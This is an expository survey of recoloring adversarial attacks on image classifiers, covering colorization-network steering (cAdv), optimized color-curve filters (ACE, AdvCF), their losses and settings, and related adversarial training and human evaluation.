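# Colorization and image-filter adversarial attacks on image classifiers

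## What recoloring attacks are and how they are measured

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories such as "golf cart" or "street sign". An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it but a person still recognizes the object at once. Most attacks add faint noise to the pixels. A recoloring attack instead changes the colors, sometimes by a lot, and leaves shapes and layout in place. For example, it might turn a brown sofa green or give the whole photograph a warm cast.

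The attacks recolor images in different ways. Some steer a colorization network, a neural network that predicts colors for a grayscale image. Others adjust the settings of a photo-editing filter until the classifier fails, and one puts a sheet of colored film in front of the camera. Researchers repeatedly ask whether the results pass for ordinary pictures and whether training on them makes a classifier more reliable on photos that people have edited without meaning to fool it. An attack can also have a protective purpose. In *A Differentiable Color Filter for Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) present theirs as a way to shield photos shared online from unethical classifiers, reasoning that people already put filters on their pictures.

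### Scores, losses and access

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each category and picks the category with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities. If a photo of a cat gets logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "car", softmax gives about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the classifier picks "cat".

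An untargeted attack succeeds if the label becomes anything other than "cat". A targeted attack succeeds only if the label becomes the one the attacker chose, say "car". In either case the attacker needs a number that tells how far the classifier still is from the desired mistake, and several of the color attacks take theirs from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In words, the untargeted loss is the lead of the correct category over its strongest rival. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, write it as

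$$L_{\mathrm{CW}}(x') = \max\Big(Z(x')_l - \max_{i \neq l} Z(x')_i,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $Z(x')_i$ the logit of category $i$, and $l$ the original label. The number $\kappa$ (kappa), zero or more, sets how clear a mistake the attacker wants before the loss stops rewarding further change.

For the unaltered cat image, the loss is 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose a recoloring changes the logits to 3.2 for cat, 3.9 for dog and 1.5 for car. The attack has worked, because cat is now 0.7 below dog. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss has reached its minimum of 0 and the search can stop. With $\kappa = 2$, the loss is −0.7 and the search continues until dog leads by 2. Carlini and Wagner published the targeted version of the loss, which is the highest logit among the other categories minus the target's logit. If the target is "car", the same recoloring lowers this loss only from 4 to 2.4,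 so the targeted attack has not yet succeeded.

The common alternative is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses in their small-noise attack. Cross-entropy was the worst, requiring about three times as much distortion as the best.

The attacker lowers the loss by following its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each number the attacker may adjust. The attack repeatedly changes these numbers by a small step that lowers the loss, then moves any that have left their permitted range back inside it. In a small-noise attack, the adjustable numbers are the pixel values, about 150,000 of them in a 224 by 224 color image, whereas in a recoloring attack they are the settings of the recoloring, which can be far fewer.

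Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights. An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and see the model's outputs. They must either use trial and error or attack a different model and hope for transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool another. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, add a gray-box class for everything in between and acknowledge that no clear line divides the three. Papers report a success rate, which is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the category the attacker chose.

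### Pixel distance and what the eye notices

Small-noise attacks stay small because their designers cap a distance between the original and the altered image. The distances come from one family,

$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $v$ lists the change to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $p = 2$ this is ordinary Euclidean distance. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, and $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed at all.

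Leaving aside pixels already near full red, adding 0.1 to the red value of every pixel in a 224-by-224 photo changes all 50,176 pixels and gives an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1 and an $L_2$ distance of 0.1 × 224 = 22.4. Small-noise work frequently caps the $L_\infty$ distance at 8/255, or 0.031, so this tint is about three times that limit. Most people would attribute it to evening light or the camera's white balance. If each red value instead goes up or down by 0.1 at random, the number of changed pixels and both distances stay the same, but the picture looks speckled.

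At one setting, Zhao and colleagues measured an $L_2$ distance of 40.6 between their recolored images and the originals, compared with 5.3 for a standard small-noise attack. They saw noisy patterns in the small-noise images but not in their own, though they judged this from example images rather than a study with viewers.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) explains that a uniform change keeps the relations between pixels. Two pixels that matched before still match, and edges and shading are preserved. Pixel distance doesn't capture any of this, and it misses much else. For example, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a huge one in any $L_p$ distance.

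RGB, the usual format for storing color, gives each pixel an amount of red, green and blue. Distances between RGB values match perceived differences only weakly, and brightness is mixed into all three numbers. The CIELAB color space separates lightness from color. Its L channel holds lightness, while a runs roughly from green to red and b from blue to yellow. Equal distances in CIELAB are meant to look about equally large. An attacker can change a and b but leave L alone, as *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2020) does, which keeps the light and dark structure of the photo. A colorization network takes the same L channel as its grayscale input.

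### Indistinguishable and non-suspicious images

The caps on pixel distance were supposed to make the altered image indistinguishable from the original. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers need that, and sorted attackers by what they are free to do. An attacker limited to indistinguishable changes must alter a given image in ways a person could not detect. One who must only preserve content can make visible changes as long as the picture still shows the same person or thing. An attacker who needs a non-suspicious input can submit anything that looks real to a person. The least constrained attackers need only include some payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email, or have no constraints at all.

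They then looked for a real product or service where an attacker's altered image would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the video or film it off a television, and viewers tolerate the result. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They acknowledge that subtlety often helps, because it makes an attack easier to deny and slower to discover, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change will use a cruder one that works. In practice, people who see an attack image also seldom have the original to compare it with.

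Color attacks take advantage of this. Zhao and colleagues aim for non-suspicious images because people see such images in isolation. They use "non-suspicious" a little more narrowly than Gilmer does, since a recoloring attack starts from a particular photo and must keep its content. Li and colleagues classify color changes as content-preserving for that reason. The 2018 argument can be taken further, since some attackers, such as the boxing pirate, don't need even a non-suspicious image. The standard matters when someone watching would object to a doctored picture, or when the photo's owner wants it to look good, as in the privacy case.

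Whether an image looks unsuspicious is harder to verify than whether its pixel distance is small, because only people can judge it. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, which is an attack image with no limit on pixel distance. The model must label the original image correctly. After the change, people must still give the image the same label, and the model must give a different one. People also rate how modified the images look, and the average rating of the attacked images may differ from that of untouched images by at most a tolerance $\Delta$, which the paper sets at 0.2. Because the averages are taken over a whole source of images, a grainy snapshot counts as normal in a collection of grainy snapshots.

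Earlier descriptions of unrestricted examples already included an informal requirement that the image not look modified to a viewer, but many papers never tested this with people. Fazlija and colleagues showed viewers images from three color attacks, and all three attacks failed the requirement. Some papers still use the older requirement that changes be invisible. *Adversarial Color Film* (Hu and Shi, 2022) defines an adversarial image as one whose change is too small for people to perceive, but then describes results that resemble photos taken on a hazy day.

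### From random hue shifts to optimized filters

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced the first color attack, which used no gradients. The attack converts a picture to the HSV color space, which describes each pixel by hue (its place on the color wheel), saturation (its colorfulness) and value (its brightness). It then adds one random number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, leaving value unchanged. If the classifier still answers correctly, the attack draws new numbers, up to 1,000 times, and widens the range for the saturation shift with each try so that milder changes come first. On small images from ten categories, this cut one network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The method does not prevent unrealistic colors, such as a green face, and Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) object in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples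 via Semantic Manipulation* that people can easily tell the results apart from real photos.

ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and Feizi introduced a year later, replaces the two random numbers with a flexible mapping from colors to colors, so every pixel of a given color changes to the same new color. The attack stores the mapping at the points of a coarse grid in color space, interpolates between them, and uses gradients to adjust the grid values. A hard limit caps how far any grid color may move. A penalty on uneven movement makes similar colors shift in similar ways, so that if green gets lighter, yellow-green does too. The loss printed in the paper has the sign of the targeted Carlini-Wagner form; an untargeted attack needs the two logits swapped. Laidlaw and Feizi ran the attack in both RGB and CIELUV, a color space related to CIELAB. In their example, the RGB version left bright green blotches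 and the CIELUV version looked more realistic.

The other attacks differ mostly in how they choose colors. cAdv, which Bhattad and colleagues made public before ReColorAdv appeared, uses a colorization network. ColorFool returns to random shifts but restricts them according to what each region of the image shows. ACE and AdvCF, both by Zhao, Liu and Larson, keep ReColorAdv's single mapping for the whole image but simplify it to a color curve, a function from input brightness to output brightness within a color channel, like the curves tool in photo software. AdvCF limits the curve's parameters directly, which gives the attack an explicit filter space, the set of all edits the filter can make within its limits. Zhao and colleagues criticize ReColorAdv for setting its parameters in one space and its limits in another, which makes it hard to say what an attacker can do within given limits.

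### Training on worst-case edits

An explicit set of allowed edits is also what a defender needs for adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst loss that an attacker could cause in place of the loss on each original image. For a color filter the problem becomes

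$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\phi \in \Phi} L\big(\theta, F_\phi(x), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, and $F_\phi(x)$ is the image after a filter with settings $\phi$ from the filter space $\Phi$. Mądry and colleagues wrote the formula for small added noise. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside trains the model on the images the attack finds. The attack is run against the current weights, so the training images change as the model does.

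Training on random edits replaces the maximum with an average over $\Phi$. The difference matters when failures are rare. If a model misclassifies a photo under one in a hundred allowed recolorings, this barely affects the average, but an attacker who tries 1,000 random recolorings has a more than 99.99% chance of finding a failure. Adversarial training concentrates on the recolorings that cause these failures. It is far from clear that this also helps with ordinary edits, such as brightening a holiday photo, because they aren't chosen to fool the model.

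Hosseini and Poovendran trained a network on randomly color-shifted images alongside the originals. This raised accuracy under their attack from 5.7% to 69.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.6% to 89.9%. They expected the network to remain vulnerable to other kinds of changes. A network that Mądry's group had trained on worst-case small noise classified only 8.4% of images correctly under the same color shifts, so its protection against noise did not carry over to color shifts.

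Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy on attacked images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and use the worst image it finds. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defenses against small noise that turned out to be less robust than first reported.

### Three attacks, two names

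ACE refers to the first color-curve attack by Zhao, Liu and Larson, from the conference paper *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, and AdvCF refers to their later redesign, which has explicit limits on its parameters. The first drafts used the names the other way round. In the February 2020 draft of the conference paper, the first attack was named Adversarial Color Filtering, or AdvCF. The November 2020 draft of a longer study, *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), used the name ACE for the redesigned attack, which became the Adversarial Color Filter, or AdvCF, by the final version.

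Hu and Shi then used the abbreviation AdvCF for Adversarial Color Film, an attack unrelated to the other two. It searches for the color and opacity of a translucent film to place in front of a camera lens. The name "color-film attack" is less likely to cause confusion.

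## Attacks that steer a colorization network

A grayscale photo doesn't show whether a T-shirt was blue, red or green, so a program that colorizes the photo has to pick a color. cAdv, which Bhattad and colleagues made public in April 2019 together with a texture attack named tAdv, uses that choice to fool a classifier. It removes a photo's colors and has a colorization network recolor it, steering the network toward colors that make the classifier give a chosen wrong label. The network has learned from real photos which colors usually go where, so Bhattad and colleagues expected that the color changes could be large without making the picture look doctored.

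### A network that takes color hints

The colorization network comes from *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*, in which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017) built a tool for coloring black-and-white photos with a few clicks. The network takes three inputs, each the size of the picture: the grayscale photo (CIELAB's L channel), the color hints, and a mask. The hints are *a* and *b* values wherever the user has picked a color, and zeros elsewhere. The mask is 1 at each hint and 0 elsewhere. It distinguishes a gray hint from no hint, since both are encoded as *a* = *b* = 0. The network outputs *a* and *b* values for every pixel, which combine with the original L channel to make a color picture.

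Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 1.3 million photos from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photos that is also commonly used to train classifiers. They removed the colors, then revealed the true color at a few random spots to simulate a user's clicks. The number of spots varied by photo and averaged about eight. For one photo in a hundred, they revealed every color so that the network would learn to copy its hints. The network isn't forced to copy them, however, and its output was slightly off even when it received all the true colors.

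A hint therefore strongly influences the network's choice of color, and its effect usually spreads across the object it lands on. It can also spread further. In one example from the 2017 paper, the color that a user chose for a pair of jeans leaks into the background. The network also follows hints that make no sense. When Zhang and colleagues put three green hints on an actor's face, the face came out green. Training on natural photos therefore does not rule out absurd colors, although the network supplies sensible ones where the hints leave it free.

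Even without an attack, people can often spot a colorization network's output. Zhang and colleagues showed viewers a real photo and a recolored one for a second each and asked which was fake. A perfect colorizer would fool them half the time. The network fooled them 18.6% of the time without hints, and 30.0% of the time after a novice spent a minute placing hints with the help of suggested colors. cAdv has an advantage over the novice because it starts with a color photo and can take its hints from the true colors.

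### Changing the weights or changing the hints

Write $C(X_L, X_{ab}, M; \theta)$ for the picture that the colorization network makes from the lightness $X_L$, the hints $X_{ab}$ and the mask $M$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Let $f$ be the classifier, $t$ the label the attacker wants, and $J$ the cross-entropy loss for that label. Bhattad and colleagues tried two ways to make this loss small. One changes the weights of the colorization network:

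$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; J\big(f(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M; \theta)),\, t\big)$$

The other freezes the weights and changes the hints and the mask:

$$(X_{ab}^{*}, M^{*}) = \arg\min_{X_{ab},\, M}\; J\big(f(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M; \theta)),\, t\big)$$

In both versions, the attacker backpropagates the gradient from the classifier's output through the recolored picture into the colorization network, which requires the weights of both networks. Anyone can download the colorization network, so the harder requirement to meet is white-box access to the classifier.

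Changing the colorization network's weights is the easier optimization problem, but it produces unrealistic colors. The weights hold everything the network has learned about natural color, and the objective doesn't reward preserving any of it. The optimizer can therefore overwrite that knowledge to produce a single image that fools the classifier. True-color hints don't prevent this, because the altered weights can cancel their effect on the output.

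With the weights frozen, the attacker has roughly the same controls as a user of Zhang's tool. Whatever the hints are, the network still tends to keep colors inside object boundaries and fill the remaining areas with ordinary colors. Bhattad and colleagues got natural-looking pictures only when they froze the weights. They also tried changing the hints alone and the mask alone. Both attacks worked, but they took longer and the pictures looked slightly worse.

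Unlike a user, the attacker can set mask values between 0 and 1, because a gradient search only works on values that can change by small amounts. As the formula is written, the attack can change every entry in both grids. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 100,352 hint values and 50,176 mask values, or 150,528 in total, the same as the number of pixel values in the picture. A color curve makes smooth changes because it has few settings, but cAdv has as many settings as a small-noise attack, and its changes are smooth only because they pass through the colorization network.

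It also follows that freezing the weights makes plausible colors likely without guaranteeing them. The green face came from frozen weights too.

Later papers don't all describe the same version of cAdv. Shamsabadi and colleagues, who call the attack BigAdv, give the formula that fine-tunes the network's weights for each image, and they warn that poorly chosen hints or hint positions may badly distort the colors. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which introduces a later color attack, describes cAdv as jointly varying the hints and mask, as do Zhao and colleagues. People now usually use "cAdv" to mean the version with frozen weights.

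### Deciding which colors to keep

An umbrella can be nearly any color, but a purple road looks wrong. Bhattad and colleagues therefore wanted the attack to make its large color changes to objects like umbrellas, and they used the colorization network itself to find such objects.

For each pixel the network can predict a probability for every possible color, not just a single best guess. Zhang and colleagues added this output so that their tool could suggest colors to users. They divided the a-b plane into squares 10 units wide and kept the 313 squares that contain colors a screen can show. Where the network puts nearly all the probability on a few neighboring colors, the color is predictable from the grayscale picture. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

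$$H = -\sum_{q=1}^{313} p_q \log_2 p_q$$

Suppose the network gives a road pixel a probability of 0.9 for gray, 0.05 for a bluish gray and 0.05 for a brownish one. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 2 × 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.57 bits. If an umbrella pixel gets 0.25 each for red, blue, green and yellow, its entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. The maximum, with all 313 colors equally likely, is about 8.3 bits.

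The attack decides what to protect by groups of pixels, because single pixels are too small a unit. It slightly blurs the a and b channels of the original photo to remove speckle, then uses k-means to sort the pixels into eight clusters of similar color. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of several centers, then moves the centers, and repeats until they settle. The attack averages the entropy within each cluster and draws its hints, with their true colors, from the *k* clusters with the lowest average. In the street scene, the road cluster would get hints to keep it gray, and a red umbrella would get none.

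The clusters depend only on color, not position, so different objects of the same color can share a cluster. If the umbrella in the photo is gray, for example, it falls in the same cluster as the road. If it makes up a tenth of that cluster, the average entropy is 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 2, or about 0.71 bits. This is still low, so the attack may also place gray hints on the umbrella, which would keep it from recoloring the most convenient object in the picture. A small, predictable object can also share a cluster with a large, unpredictable one and get no hints to preserve its color.

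The hints are only a starting point. The search adjusts the hints and mask together, so it can weaken a gray hint on the road if that helps fool the classifier.

### Settings

Bhattad and colleagues chose 50 hints, taken from the four most predictable of the eight clusters (*k* = 4). They judged this the best compromise between color variety, realism and robustness to defenses. They call this setting cAdv₄, where the subscript is *k*. A larger *k* spreads the true colors over more of the picture, which brings the result closer to the original and limits the new colors the attacker can introduce.

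The number of hints requires a similar compromise. With too few, little ties the picture to its true colors, and the network may choose colors that don't suit the scene. Adding hints helps up to a point, but with too many, the attack has to match a dense set of true colors and still fool the classifier. Few colorings do both, so the search may put strange colors in the gaps between hints.

The network usually received far fewer than fifty hints in training. Fewer than one training photo in 500 had that many under the distribution Zhang and colleagues used to draw random hints, not counting photos with every color revealed. In their tests, though, the network's output kept getting closer to the true colors as they revealed more points, and it still did better than the older methods with as many as 500 random points.

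cAdv adjusts the hints and mask with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.0001. Each Adam step usually changes a value by about the learning rate or less, so after 100 steps a mask value that started at 0 would typically have reached 0.01 at most. Zhao and colleagues raised the rate to 0.001 because they wanted the attack to finish within 100 steps. They also used hints from two clusters instead of four, because they were adjusting each attack until all of them transferred about equally well.

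The small steps suggest that cAdv may work mainly by slightly changing many input entries, whose effects the colorization network adds up and spreads over whole regions, rather than by adding a few bold hints as a person would. If so, some of its success could come from the network's sensitivity to unusual inputs rather than from choosing among equally natural colors.

### Colors that go with a label

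Bhattad and colleagues also conclude from the attack that classifiers associate certain colors with certain labels, though the evidence is informal. In the version that changes the network's weights, with no hints to hold the colors in place, the optimizer added green tints when the target label was "golf cart" and turned a road blue when it was "tench", a freshwater fish. They note that these colors are common in photos of the target class.

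This is plausible because golf carts usually stand on grass, and training a classifier only to get labels right doesn't discourage it from using the grass. But the evidence is a few pictures rather than a count over many labels, and the optimizer changed much more than the average color. A simple check would be to tint ordinary street photos blue by hand and see whether the probability of "tench" goes up. If it doesn't, the blue road's effect must come from some finer pattern in the coloring.

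Green tints and blue roads also make an attack easy to notice. The colors that push a classifier most directly toward a label may be the ones that look out of place to a person, and the hints are there partly to keep the attack from using those colors.

### Color edges without lightness edges

Bhattad and colleagues suggest another reason why recoloring works, though they did not test it. In most photos, color and lightness change together. A red car, for example, is also lighter or darker than the road behind it. cAdv keeps the lightness channel and changes the colors, so it can put a color boundary within a surface of uniform lightness. A classifier's training images may contain few such boundaries, leaving it without a reliable response to them.

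The colorization network can draw color edges where the lightness has none. Zhang and colleagues gave it a plain gray square on a black background, with a blue hint and a red hint inside the square. The network drew a seam between the two colors, although the lightness inside the square was uniform. The seam wasn't straight, and its shape and sharpness depended on the colors. They found similar behavior in natural photos.

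It is less clear whether such edges are rare outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues write that color almost never changes without lightness in natural images, but vision scientists are divided on this. *Independence of color and luminance edges in natural scenes* (Hansen and Gegenfurtner, 2009) examined more than 700 color-calibrated photos and found that equal-lightness edges exist and are no rarer than edges in lightness alone. *How redundant are luminance and chrominance information in natural scenes?* calls the literature contradictory, citing a 2003 study which found that the two kinds of edge are not independent and a 2008 study in which lightness defines most edges and color adds little.

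These findings conflict less than it seems, at least for the question about classifiers. Hansen and Gegenfurtner also found that most edges combine color and lightness in varying proportions, so pure color edges can be as common as pure lightness edges and still make up a small share of the total. Pure color edges could still be rare in the images classifiers receive, but the stronger claim that they are practically absent from natural scenes looks wrong.

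Another objection is that recoloring attacks don't need new edges. Hosseini and Poovendran's uniform color shifts create none, yet they made a network fail on most images. Unfamiliar edges may add to cAdv's effect, but they can't be the general reason classifiers fail on recolored images. One could measure how much they add by comparing cAdv's images with others that have as many equal-lightness edges, but in colors that weren't optimized to fool the classifier.

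### Changing one word of a caption

The same method works on models that describe pictures in sentences. Bhattad and colleagues attacked a captioning model using photos from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions written by people. The attacker chooses a complete target caption with words $t_1, t_2, \dots$, and the loss adds up the cross-entropy over the word positions:

$$L_{\text{caption}} = \sum_{w} J\big(g(x')_w,\, t_w\big)$$

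Here $x'$ is the recolored picture and $g(x')_w$ is the captioning model's prediction for the $w$-th word. The attack changes only the hints and mask, as in the attack on classifiers.

The attack is meant to change exactly one word of the caption. In the examples, the second word becomes "dog" and the rest stays the same. This is harder than causing just any error in the caption, because the new colors must change the prediction at one position without changing the others. The search stops once the model produces the target caption in consecutive steps.

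### What cAdv cannot do

The colorization network accepts only pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so the attack can't produce a full-size photo. Because of this limit, Zhao and colleagues had to leave cAdv out of their retraining experiments, which used images of 32 by 32 pixels. An attacker could enlarge the new color channels and combine them with the full-size lightness channel, but the resulting picture would differ from the one the attack optimized and might not fool the classifier.

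The colors tend to change in patches. Zhao and colleagues noticed these local stains in cAdv's pictures and attributed them to the sparse hints. They found the targeted examples in the 2020 version of the cAdv paper unnatural because of large changes in small areas, although viewers in their own study, which used untargeted attacks, preferred cAdv's pictures to those of their filter. Patches may matter less on a busy background than on a wall or a face, where viewers expect an even color. The entropy ranking doesn't account for this because it only estimates whether a region could plausibly have another color. A plain wall could be almost any color, but it would still look odd with a pink stain in the middle.

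cAdv's most consequential limit is perhaps that it sets no explicit bound on how far the colors may move. The attacker can influence the amount of change only indirectly, through the number of hints and the clusters they come from. Two photos attacked with 50 hints each and the same *k* may change by very different amounts. Zhao and colleagues therefore raise the same objection to cAdv as to ReColorAdv.

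People also can't easily retrace how the attack changed the colors. They could copy a color curve into photo software, but the network turns the hints into colors through internal steps.

### Newer colorizers and image generators

The closest successor to cAdv appears to be Sahay's 2021 workshop paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, which adapts the method to vision transformers. These classifiers cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Sahay replaced Zhang's network with ColTran, a colorization model that is itself a transformer. ColTran first colors a small, coarse version of the picture pixel by pixel, and further networks then refine its colors and enlarge it.

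Sahay reports misclassification rates of 92.6%, 93.1% and 92.0% for a small, a medium and a large vision transformer, and 90.0% for a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer. The attack on the hybrid combined a gradient from the convolutional part, using the original cAdv method with hints and mask, with a gradient from the transformer, using ColTran as the colorizer. The models already misclassified between 16% and 24% of unaltered photos, and it isn't clear whether the reported rates exclude those photos. If they include them, the share of misclassifications caused by the attack is somewhat lower than the reported rates.

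There is more reason to doubt that the attack steers ColTran the way cAdv steers its network. Sahay's main formula adds a signed gradient step to the image itself, like a small-noise attack, and weights the gradient by the classifier's attention to each part of the image. But taking the sign discards the size of each entry, so positive weights don't change the step. The paper also defines the loss in one place as the vision transformer's and in another as ColTran's. Sahay concedes that the ColTran version gives up some control over the coloring and relies on small steps to keep the images realistic. No viewers rated the results, so the experiment is better evidence that vision transformers are vulnerable than that a newer colorizer hides attacks better.

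Better colorizers have appeared since. *Uncolorable Examples* (2025) lists BigColor, which uses a generative network to produce more vivid colors, and DDColor, which uses a transformer to keep colors consistent across the picture. The paper attacks colorizers by adding imperceptible changes to grayscale pictures so that they cannot be colored without the owner's permission. Its aim is the opposite of cAdv's, but if tiny input changes can make a colorizer fail, a search like cAdv's, which freely adjusts a colorizer's inputs, may find bad colorings as well as natural ones.

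cAdv depends on a colorization network that accepts hints and a mask as inputs. If one of these models takes only a grayscale picture, a similar attack would have to alter the model's weights, its internal values or the picture itself. Bhattad and colleagues got unrealistic colors when they altered the weights.

Recent attacks more often use general image generators. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. After each step, the attack adjusts the image along the gradient that makes a classifier more confident in the target label. As in cAdv, a trained generator keeps the result close to natural images while the attack pushes it toward misclassification. ScoreAdv isn't a recoloring attack, because it adjusts the whole image rather than only its colors.

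*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses only the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs it. The attack adjusts the code until the reconstructed picture fools a substitute classifier, then uses that picture to try to fool other classifiers. Its changes are smooth and spread over large areas, like cAdv's. But it also penalizes changing any pixel's value by more than a set amount, a kind of limit that cAdv had dropped.

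## Attacks that optimize a photo editor's color curve

ACE and AdvCF recolor a photo with three color curves, one each for red, green and blue, whereas cAdv uses a colorization network. The attacker uses gradients from the classifier to choose the curves' shapes, then applies the curves to the whole photo. At the usual settings, the curves have 192 adjustable numbers in total, compared with 150,528 for cAdv, and plotting the curves shows what the edit does.

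The curve comes from an automatic retouching system that Hu, He and colleagues described in *Exposure* (2017) and released as code (2018). The system applies five edits to a raw photo, chosen from eight filters such as exposure and white balance, and learns to make its results resemble a collection of retouched photos. It learns by gradients, so every filter had to be differentiable, meaning that the system can calculate the effect of a small change in a setting. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the smooth curves of photo software with straight segments. An attacker also needs differentiable filters and can use the same curve to make a classifier fail.

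### A curve made of straight pieces

Divide the range of channel values, from 0 to 1, into $K$ pieces of equal width, and give each piece a positive parameter $\theta_k$. In the AdvCF paper, Zhao and colleagues write the curve as

$$F_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{sum}}} + \big(Kx-(k-1)\big)\,\frac{\theta_k}{\theta_{\text{sum}}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i$$

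where $x$ is a pixel's value in one channel and $k$ is the number of the piece it falls in. The first term is the curve's height at the start of that piece. The second adds a share of the piece's own rise, depending on how far into the piece $x$ lies. The ACE formula leaves out the division because it requires the parameters to sum to 1.

With $K=4$ and parameters 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which already sum to 1, an input of 0.6 falls in the third piece, which runs from 0.5 to 0.75. The first two pieces contribute 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The input lies 4 × 0.6 − 2 = 0.4 of the way through the third piece, which adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the output is 0.78.

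The slope of each piece is $K\theta_k/\theta_{\text{sum}}$, so the four slopes here are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. A slope above 1 adds contrast by moving similar values apart, and a slope below 1 reduces it by moving them closer together. This curve brightens the photo, mostly in the middle of the range, and reduces contrast in the highlights.

If all the parameters are equal, each is $1/K$ of the sum. The formula then gives $(k-1)/K + x - (k-1)/K = x$, and the photo doesn't change. Both attacks start from this straight line. The ends of the curve never move, because both terms are zero at $x=0$ and all the pieces add up to 1 at $x=1$. Because no parameter is negative, the curve never falls, so a pixel with more red than another before the edit cannot have less red afterward.

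### A separate curve for each channel

The two papers leave it unclear whether the three channels share a curve. In the ACE paper, Zhao and colleagues write that the filter works on the channels in parallel and has $K$ parameters in total, which suggests one shared curve. In the AdvCF paper, they describe the channels as independent and refer to a single photo's "color curves" in the plural.

The attack almost certainly uses a separate curve for each color channel. The color filter in *Exposure* has its own parameters for red, green and blue. A shared curve would change a gray pixel's three equal values equally, so it could not give a gray wall a warm tint. Converting AdvCF's images to grayscale also undoes much of the attack, which would be odd if the attack mostly changed brightness. The ACE paper's "in total" is therefore best read as a count for each channel. With $K=64$, the three curves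 have 192 parameters in all, while a photo of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 pixel values.

Even with separate curves for red, green and blue, a pixel's new red value depends only on its old red value. If a yellow taxi and a white van have the same red value, they will still have the same red value after the edit. ReColorAdv computes a pixel's new color from all three values together, so it could change the taxi alone.

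### ACE and its penalty

ACE looks for curves that fool the classifier without departing far from the straight line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\mathrm{CW}}\big(F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_{i}\Big(\theta_i - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

The first term is the Carlini-Wagner loss, the correct category's score minus the highest score among the other categories. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$ (lambda), that grows as the parameters move away from their starting value. Zhao and colleagues use $K=64$ and $\lambda=5$. They run Adam for up to 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and stop early if the search stops making progress. Processing photos in batches of 25 took about two seconds per photo on one graphics processor.

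Once the classifier is wrong by the required margin, the first term stops falling and the penalty moves the curve back toward the straight line. ACE therefore tends to find curves just strong enough to reach that margin. But the penalty is not a hard limit, so ACE can still use a very strong curve if that lowers the first term by more than it raises the penalty.

The penalty also depends on $K$, the number of pieces the attacker uses, even when the curve stays the same. It equals $\lambda/K$ times the average squared difference between a piece's slope and 1. With $\lambda=5$, the four-piece curve from the example has a penalty of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. Splitting each piece into 16 with the same slope gives a 64-piece curve that changes the photo in the same way but has a penalty of only 0.016. Raising $K$ without raising $\lambda$ therefore weakens the penalty as well as making the curve more flexible.

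### AdvCF and its limits

AdvCF drops the penalty and limits the parameters directly. Zhao and colleagues give this procedure:

1. Set every parameter to $1/K$, which leaves the photo unchanged.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the Carlini-Wagner loss with respect to the parameters, using the current filtered photo.
3. Update the parameters to $\theta - \alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$. Dividing by the gradient's length gives every step the same length, $\alpha$.
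4. Raise any parameter below $1/K$ to $1/K$, and lower any above $\epsilon/K$ to $\epsilon/K$.
5. Apply the new curves to the original photo.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then return a filtered photo that the classifier gets wrong.

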